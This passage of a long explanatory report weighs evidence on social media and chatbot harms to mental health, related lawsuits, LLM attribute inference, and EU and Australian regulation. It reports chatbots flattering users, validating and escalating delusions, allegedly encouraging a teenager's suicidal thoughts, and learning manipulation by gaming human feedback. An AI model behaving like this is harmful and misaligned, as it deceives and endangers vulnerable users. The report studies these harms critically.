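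Companies know more about individual users than outsiders do, and some of their research has leaked or come out in court. In internal Facebook research that a former employee disclosed in 2021, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that the research covered twelve problems, and that body image was the only one for which more of the affected girls said Instagram made it worse than said it made it better. Both statements rely on the girls' own judgement of Instagram's effect, and a girl cannot easily know how she would have felt without the app.

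A later internal study combined a survey of teenagers with records of what Instagram had shown them. For teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, posts about body shape and disordered eating made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers said they could not tell whether the posts had upset these teenagers or whether the teenagers had sought them out because they were already unhappy. Even if the unhappiness came first, the finding suggests that the teenagers with most reason to avoid these posts were seeing them about three times as often as the others.

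Court filings in 2025 described another Meta project, from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs said Meta buried the result, while Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The published experiments found effects in the same direction. Machidon also cites TikTok documents that linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory. This link is a correlation, and the extracts come from legal briefs against TikTok, so the company's opponents chose them.

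### How a small shift moves people over a line

An average effect of about 0.05 standard deviations would be negligible for most people. But clinicians often use a cutoff on a scale of distress, and in a large population an effect of that size would move many people across it.

Suppose distress follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and 10% of people score above the cutoff. The cutoff is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's distress rises by 0.05 standard deviations, the cutoff is only 1.23 above the new average, and about 10.9% of people exceed it. In a population of 100 million, roughly 900,000 more people would score above the cutoff.

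The calculation assumes that everyone's distress rises by the same amount, that the curve is normal near the cutoff, and that the increase lasts. The result changes if the same average increase is concentrated in fewer people.

| Who bears an average rise of 0.05 s.d. | Share above the cutoff | Extra people among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.05 s.d. each | 10.9% | about 900,000 |
| A random 5% of people, by 1 s.d. each | 11.4% | about 1.4 million |
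| Only the 10% already above the cutoff, by 0.5 s.d. each | 10.0% | none |

In the last row, ten million people who were already ill become noticeably worse. This may be the worst case of all, yet a count of new cases would miss it because nobody crosses the line. The 900,000 people who cross the line in the first row were all just below it beforehand and feel only slightly worse. A headline about 900,000 new cases would be correct under these assumptions, but it would exaggerate how much any one person had suffered.

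### The trials of 2026

American courts have been considering whether companies should pay for harm to particular people. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had harmed a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Good Morning America (2026) reported that ten jurors sided with her on every question and two sided with the companies.

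Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked jurors whether YouTube was "negligent in the design or operation" of its platform and whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." In California, a substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. Jurors in a civil case need only find a claim more likely true than false, and nine of the twelve must agree to reach a verdict.

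The jurors had to decide about one person's childhood, and nobody can know how it would have gone without YouTube. Scientists study how often something happens across many people and how large the effect is. The verdict is not evidence that the average effect is large. It is compatible with a very small average effect, since a product can badly harm one person and leave most others unharmed.

Section 230, an American statute of 1996, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), Kaley's lawyers therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The jury had to separate harm caused by the design from harm caused by the posts, which experiments have hardly begun to do. The trial judge refused the companies a new trial in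 June, and both appealed in July.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. Good Morning America noted that the case also included claims that the company had concealed information about child sexual exploitation. The size of the penalty therefore does not measure harm to mental health.

In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, claiming that it had broken consumer protection laws. A judge was to decide the case with advice from a jury (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta settled with almost all the states soon after the trial began. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion in all (MLex, 2026), and to change the design of Instagram and Facebook. The federal judge soon approved the deal (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

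A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' depression, anxiety and eating disorders, also ended without a verdict. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled first, and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled after jury selection had begun, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because weeks of testimony about its internal research would harm it more than the payment.

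## Do chatbots damage mental health?

A feed shows people what others have posted, whereas a chatbot answers them privately and at any hour. A chatbot could therefore do harm in ways a feed cannot, such as by agreeing with a delusion or replacing a friend. It could also help someone through a bad night. Researchers have tested chatbots' effects on loneliness and dependence in trials lasting weeks, but most of what they know about delusions and suicide comes from individual cases, chat logs and a company's own counts.

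### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants answered questions about their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

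Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for their initial scores.

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this second result doesn't show that heavy use caused harm. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week. She becomes lonelier and starts talking to the chatbot for an hour each evening instead of ten minutes. The break-up caused both changes, and adjusting for how lonely she was at the start doesn't help, because the break-up happened later. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign some people an hour a day and others ten minutes.

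The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because all nine groups used it. Let t be the change in loneliness that the month would have brought anyway, c the effect of using any chatbot, and v the extra effect of a voice. Then

voice group − text group = (t + c + v) − (t + c) = v.

The effect of the chatbot itself, c, cancels out, so the comparison could not detect it even if it were large. Participants were less lonely on average at the end, but that change combines t and c. If people tend to join such a study when they feel unusually lonely, many would have felt better a month later without the chatbot.

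A comparison group that does something else solves this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with people who played word games. After three weeks, it found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. With only 183 participants, though, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

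### Warm models and cold ones

A chatbot that behaves like a friend might make people more dependent on it than one that behaves like a tool. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They found a pattern in the internal numbers of a Llama model that corresponded to seeking a relationship, for instance by expressing feelings or taking a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

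People found the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth session. The effect on attachment lasted longer. Users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a gap that widened over the month, and about 6 points keener to seek an AI's company in future. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately warm by this measure, so ordinary products may be close to the most habit-forming level of warmth.

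Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. About 23% of their participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. These figures describe trends in participants' ratings and are not diagnoses.

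Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health, an index that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimate was 0.00 s.d., with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a small effect over a month. People assigned to discuss emotional matters were slightly worse off than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 s.d. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once, those who discussed their emotions were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off. This would mean that the emotional conversations did no harm but lacked the benefit of the political ones, though the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies.

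### A year of use

A month may be too short for a chatbot to displace a friendship. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

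Following the same people over time shows which change came first, but it does not rule out other causes. For example, a new job in a strange town might first lead someone to use a chatbot and later make them lonely. Folk described the effects as small and advised against calling them a "spiral" for this reason, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The analysis was exploratory, and its more worrying half rests on one survey question.

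Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, so its users provide more direct evidence on companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Overall, however, people who used it more intensively reported higher well-being.

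Users with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to want companionship from the chatbot, so their low well-being may have come first. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot establish one researcher's claim, made in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI.

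The same team then surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. In the follow-up, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report that heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and that those with the highest use at the end spent less time with other people in person. People who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link that runs through lost human contact is weak. A rise of 1 s.d. in intensity of use went with 0.17 s.d. less contact, and each 1 s.d. of contact went with about 0.14 s.d. of well-being, so the path as a whole amounts to

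−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 s.d.

The researchers also measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so the figures would look the same if unhappiness led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey.

### A chatbot or a stranger

A chatbot's effect on a lonely person depends partly on what it replaces. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested this on 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot instructed to be a warm and supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media.

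The chatbot did not make these students lonelier. It helped them about as much as keeping a one-sentence diary, so the danger would be in choosing it over a person. The other student had some advantages no chatbot could match, because the two could meet for coffee and were going through the same thing. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now far out of date, and a better one might have helped more.

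Other researchers have found larger benefits over shorter periods. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person. They asked people how they felt soon after the conversation, whereas Li measured loneliness after two weeks. Both results can be right if the relief wears off.

### Being told that you are right

Training on users' ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, and sycophancy might damage people's relationships even if it doesn't affect their mood. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer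 was not at fault in 51% of cases.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, by about 0.5 points. They nevertheless rated their chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, and the effect on willingness to make amends was about three times as large.

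Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do but did not check who later apologised. People also do not always owe an apology. A woman whose sister borrows money and never repays it may be right to stop apologising, and a chatbot that supports her has done her no harm. The researchers chose situations similar to ones in which outsiders had blamed the person who described them, but they could not check who was to blame in each participant's own quarrel.

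Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for effects that build up over time. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. They rated people only 0.13 points above the chatbot on this measure, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

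If this comparison is what lowers satisfaction, as the researchers' analysis suggests, a chatbot could make a patient husband seem a poor listener even if he behaves no differently. The effect is small, though, and satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes. We also can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied or the neutral one made them more so, because the people without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys that asked about it. The sycophantic group felt better straight after their conversations than the other chatbot groups did, but the type of chatbot made no detectable difference to emotional well-being over the three weeks.

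When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three versions, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

### Delusions

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might strengthen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described many such cases. Some people became convinced that they had made a world-changing discovery, and others that the chatbot was conscious and had chosen them.

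Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a user and a chatbot can form a feedback loop. The user mentions a suspicion, and a chatbot inclined to agree treats it as plausible and adds detail. The user takes the reply as confirmation and states the belief more firmly. That statement becomes part of the chatbot's input, so its next reply goes further too. If the chatbot has a memory, the belief can carry over into new conversations.

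The mistake is to count the same evidence over and over. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 4. If he treats each agreeable reply as a reason to multiply the odds by 1.5, then after ten replies they are

0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 14.4,

or a probability of about 94%. The chatbot has never seen the neighbours and knows only what he has told it, so its agreement should not have moved him at all. A friend who doubted him half the time, and whose doubts he took as seriously, would have left him at 20%.

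In a case that Joseph Pierre and colleagues published in 2025, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her that she was not crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis, so doctors cannot tell whether she would have become psychotic without the chatbot. Mental illness may also lead to heavy chatbot use, because people at the start of a manic episode often sleep little and write a great deal, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

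*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Jared Moore and colleagues of chat logs from people who said they had been harmed. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and often escalated romantic talk that the user had started. This fits the feedback loop, but the logs come only from people who reported harm. If chatbots flatter other users just as much, flattery alone cannot explain why these people became ill.

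Simulations can test many models on the same situation. In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a delusion grew over 12 messages. The models more often went along with the delusion than challenged it, and they suggested help or caution in only about a third of the replies that called for it. They did worse when the script only hinted at the danger. All these models are now old. A script also cannot show how a reply would affect a person, because the next message stays the same whatever the model writes. Failure rates in such tests also don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built its mental-health tests around cases that its models had handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

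### Counting people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced changes to ChatGPT in October 2025, also estimated how many people in distress use it. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). About 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. With the 1.2 billion users of September 2026, the same rates would give 1.8 million, 840,000 and 1.8 million, but both the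 models and the users have changed since October 2025.

OpenAI called such conversations rare and hard to measure, and even good software is unreliable when the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 0.05% of users have suicidal intent, and the software flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. The measured share would then be 0.15%, and two out of three flags would be wrong. In practice, the software would also miss users who don't mention their suicidal intent.

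Even a perfect count of users in crisis would not show how many people chatbots harm, because many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot. In the United States, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many people in crisis among them. The harm is the difference between what happens to these people and what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a better one.

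OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a week does not measure whether the chatbot harms or helps them. Suppose it makes 1% of these 1.2 million people worse and helps 3%, so that it harms 12,000 and helps 36,000. If those percentages were reversed, the estimate would still be 0.15%. The estimate also leaves out people harmed in other ways, such as a man who stops taking his medicine because a chatbot praised the decision.

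### The lawsuits

Families have asked American courts to decide whether chatbots caused particular deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In May 2025 a judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families, so no jury ruled on what had caused Sewell's death.

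Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and encourage suicidal thoughts in another. Also in November, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI, some over suicides and others over delusions.

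Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).

Unlike in the cases against Meta and YouTube, the company's own software wrote the words at issue, so Section 230 may not protect the company. The families have complete transcripts, which are far better evidence of what a chatbot told one person than any survey. But the transcripts cannot show how often such conversations happen, or how many people a chatbot has talked out of suicide.

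### Chatbots built for therapy

In 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what they would have done without it, and most reports of harm from chatbots have the same limitation.

Trials of chatbots designed for treatment give stronger evidence of benefit. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had trained on conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half Therabot for four weeks, and put the rest on a waiting list. On a standard questionnaire, depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and concerns about eating and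 weight also improved more with Therabot. In 2023 Han Li and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials of mostly older and simpler chatbots, and found that the chatbots reduced depression and distress but did not clearly improve general well-being.

Trials that compare a treatment with a waiting list tend to overstate its benefit, because people on the list know they are getting nothing and some may put off seeking other help. Even so, the difference between the Therabot and waiting-list groups was large, and many people with depression have no therapist, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot may well be a waiting list.

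These results may not carry over to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Therabot's developers wrote its training material specifically for therapy, and staff watched the conversations and could step in. The trial also left out people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, whom a general chatbot is most likely to fail. A therapist, or a chatbot that imitates one well, will question a patient's gloomy or grandiose ideas, while a chatbot trained to please users may agree with those ideas.

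The evidence on general chatbots is less encouraging. In another 2025 trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had people discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o. Most later said they had followed its advice, but after two to three weeks the group was no better off than people who had talked to it about their hobbies. The advice did no detectable harm either. A trial that gave depressed people either Therabot or an ordinary chatbot, with the same staff monitoring both groups, would show how much of Therabot's benefit comes from its design.

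## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Staff watched Therabot's conversations, but that is not possible for a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, few of whom would want strangers reading their chats. Governments and companies instead rely on laws, tests before release, and software that hides personal facts, estimates ages or reorders feeds. Most of these safeguards are new, and it is much easier to find out what they require than how much harm they prevent.

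### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person, including guesses about them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian requirement to publish some officials' declarations of interests online, with their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive fact get the same strict protection as the fact itself. By that reasoning, a company that infers the nurse's pregnancy from her reading needs a special legal ground, usually her explicit consent. Also in 2022, California's attorney general concluded that consumers in the state can ask to see the inferences a business holds about them.

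The nurse can use such rights only if she suspects that the inference exists. The GDPR restrains large companies with European offices better than it restrains a stranger who spends $4 to identify her. It exempts purely personal activities, which may cover a jealous ex-husband using a chatbot, and regulators struggle to enforce it against companies abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search engine from photos on the web, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

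### Hiding the clues

Deleting names and places from a text only partly protects its writer's privacy. After Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%, because the tool left in clues such as a mention of a hook turn.

Newer methods use two LLMs. An attacker model guesses the writer's traits and identifies the words that revealed them, the other model rewrites those words, and the two repeat this until the guesses fail. Developers score the result on privacy and on usefulness, which *AgentStealth* (2025) defines as how well the new text keeps the original's meaning, readability and fluency. In a complaint about traffic, "a hook turn", which suggests the writer lives in Melbourne, can become "an awkward turn" with little loss of meaning. But someone who asks which Melbourne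 tram goes to the hospital has to name the city to get an answer.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combined rewriting with a technique that makes an LLM refuse to guess personal attributes. On open-source models, the combination cut the accuracy of inferences from about 50% to below 5%. They report that it also works across different models. However, any clue that the rewriting missed is still visible to a human reader, even if the LLM refuses to guess.

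The loss of usefulness depends on which model rewrites the text. A small model can run on the user's own computer, but some methods are prone to "utility collapse" on such models, according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025). A large commercial model rewrites better, but the user has to send it the text they want to hide. Training a small model for this task may help. *AgentStealth* reports gains of 12.3% in privacy and 6.8% in usefulness over earlier methods.

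The protection also has to hold over many posts. If each post had an independent 5% chance of revealing the writer's city, the chance that at least one of 50 posts revealed it would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Differential privacy, an older approach that adds random noise to data, can put a mathematical limit on what anyone learns. LLM rewriting usually has no such limit, so choosing how much to hide is a judgement about risk, as *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) points out.

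People might also protect themselves if they knew what software could infer about them. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had more than 250 people use an invented social network, then offered to show them what an LLM had inferred from their activity. Most said they expected to think more carefully about what they revealed online. They may not do so, however, and in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, most people who tried to remove a revealing clue failed.

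### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. It binds both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or it exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
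- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. In the case of manipulative techniques, it must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
- The distortion causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Two invented cases show how much depends on the last condition.

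| Condition | A lender's chatbot | A bookshop's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Technique or vulnerability | Picks out people deep in debt and tells them, falsely, that an offer ends tonight | Has hidden instructions to play down the books that nobody sponsored |
| Distortion of behaviour | They take a loan they would have refused with a day to think | Many more customers choose a sponsored book |
| Significant harm | They cannot repay it and lose their homes | They lose a few dollars at most |
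| Banned by Article 5? | Probably | Probably not |

The bookshop may still be breaking consumer law, which prohibits disguised advertising.

Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, it can apply to systems trained on clicks or ratings even if their developers never meant to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a model can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as the chatbots studied by Williams and colleagues did. But the guidelines do not count loneliness as a specific social or economic situation, since anybody may experience it. So if a companion app makes a lonely man feel guilty for saying goodbye, and he chats for an extra hour each night, a regulator would have to treat the guilt as a manipulative technique and show that the extra time was likely to harm him significantly. This test is poorly suited to harms that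 are slight for each person and large only in total, which are the main worry about high-reach AI.

### Testing for manipulation before release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it is based on binding legal duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them.

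Developers have handled the risks of manipulation and persuasion differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for, and that work led to its experiments on 10,101 people. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list of risks in its framework, saying it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release, even when its evidence came from testers' impressions rather than measurements.

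Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a test has ever stopped a release. The tests may also miss some cases. DeepMind's own experiments showed that a low count of manipulative tactics proves little. The standard benchmarks missed the chatbot that misled only the most gullible 2% of users, and a test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. To address this, testers could deliberately include simulated users who are lonely, deluded or in debt.

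### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main European law covering political influence by feeds. It requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions how their recommender systems work, and it places further duties on the largest platforms.

| Duty | What the platform must do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A feed without profiling | Offer at least one version that does not use a profile of the user | An Amsterdam court found in October 2025 that Meta's apps kept returning users to the profiled feed, and ordered it to respect their choice |
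| Risk assessment | Assess risks to elections, health and children every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit | The Commission has issued several preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta |
| Access for researchers | Give data to approved researchers who study these risks | The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers |

Söderlund and colleagues expected most from the risk assessments, but argued that their value would depend on how the supervising authorities used them. Enforcement has been slow. The €120 million fine on X also covered its paid blue ticks and its archive of adverts, but not its ranking. The Commission was still investigating the ranking in January 2026, when it widened the case to include X's move to a recommender based on Grok.

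The Commission has since turned to how platforms are designed. In February 2026 it made a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*). In November it also made a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of videos about topics such as sadness and body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

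A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer. It concerns whether the company assessed and reduced its risks, so even a final decision against TikTok would not establish how many people its feed had harmed.

### Political adverts

A separate EU regulation has applied to political advertising since October 2025. Every political advert must carry a label naming who paid for it. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people have provided and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose, and they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not run political adverts in the three months before a vote.

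Google and Meta responded by ending political adverts in the EU, saying that the rules were unworkable. This goes much further than the law required, since it removes all political adverts along with the microtargeted ones. It may hurt new parties most, because they have fewer other ways to reach voters. Unpaid political posts remain, including any that fake accounts promote.

The withdrawal may have little effect on opinions. In a 2020 experiment with Meta, Hunt Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from the feeds of tens of thousands of Americans for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. By then most Americans had firm opinions of Trump and Biden, so adverts about a little-known candidate could matter more.

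### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The best evidence on the law's effects comes from *Early days, early insights* (2026), a report by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. The regulator surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and again three months after.

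| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

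Platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first months, according to Social Media Today. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so a fall of ten percentage points means roughly 200,000 fewer of them had an account. Many of the 4.7 million must have been spare or forgotten accounts, or ones that children soon replaced.

Most children who still had an account did not need much deception to keep it. Half said the platform had not yet asked their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over.

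Smaller studies found similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use in the younger group would otherwise have risen too, the ban reduced it by a little more than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 136 people aged 14 and 15, in which 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created at least one.

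The regulator found little or no change in children's well-being, but this says almost nothing about whether leaving social media would help them. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's well-being by 0.05 s.d., about as much as leaving Facebook or Instagram helped adults. If one child in ten loses an account, the average improvement is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 s.d.,

and an experiment would need more than 600,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The regulator itself says the conditions for judging the policy do not yet exist.

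The most promising change may be that fewer children think those without social media miss out, which is an encouraging early sign if the harm is partly collective. However, the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the law caused this change. The fall in parents' awareness is worrying, because a child who uses Instagram secretly may be less likely to tell anyone about a frightening message.

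Australia has responded by putting more pressure on the companies. In March the regulator said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and the regulator could demand internal documents and question staff (InternetUA, *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube*, 2026). The government was then preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have moved towards similar limits before clearer results are available.

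### Rules for companion chatbots

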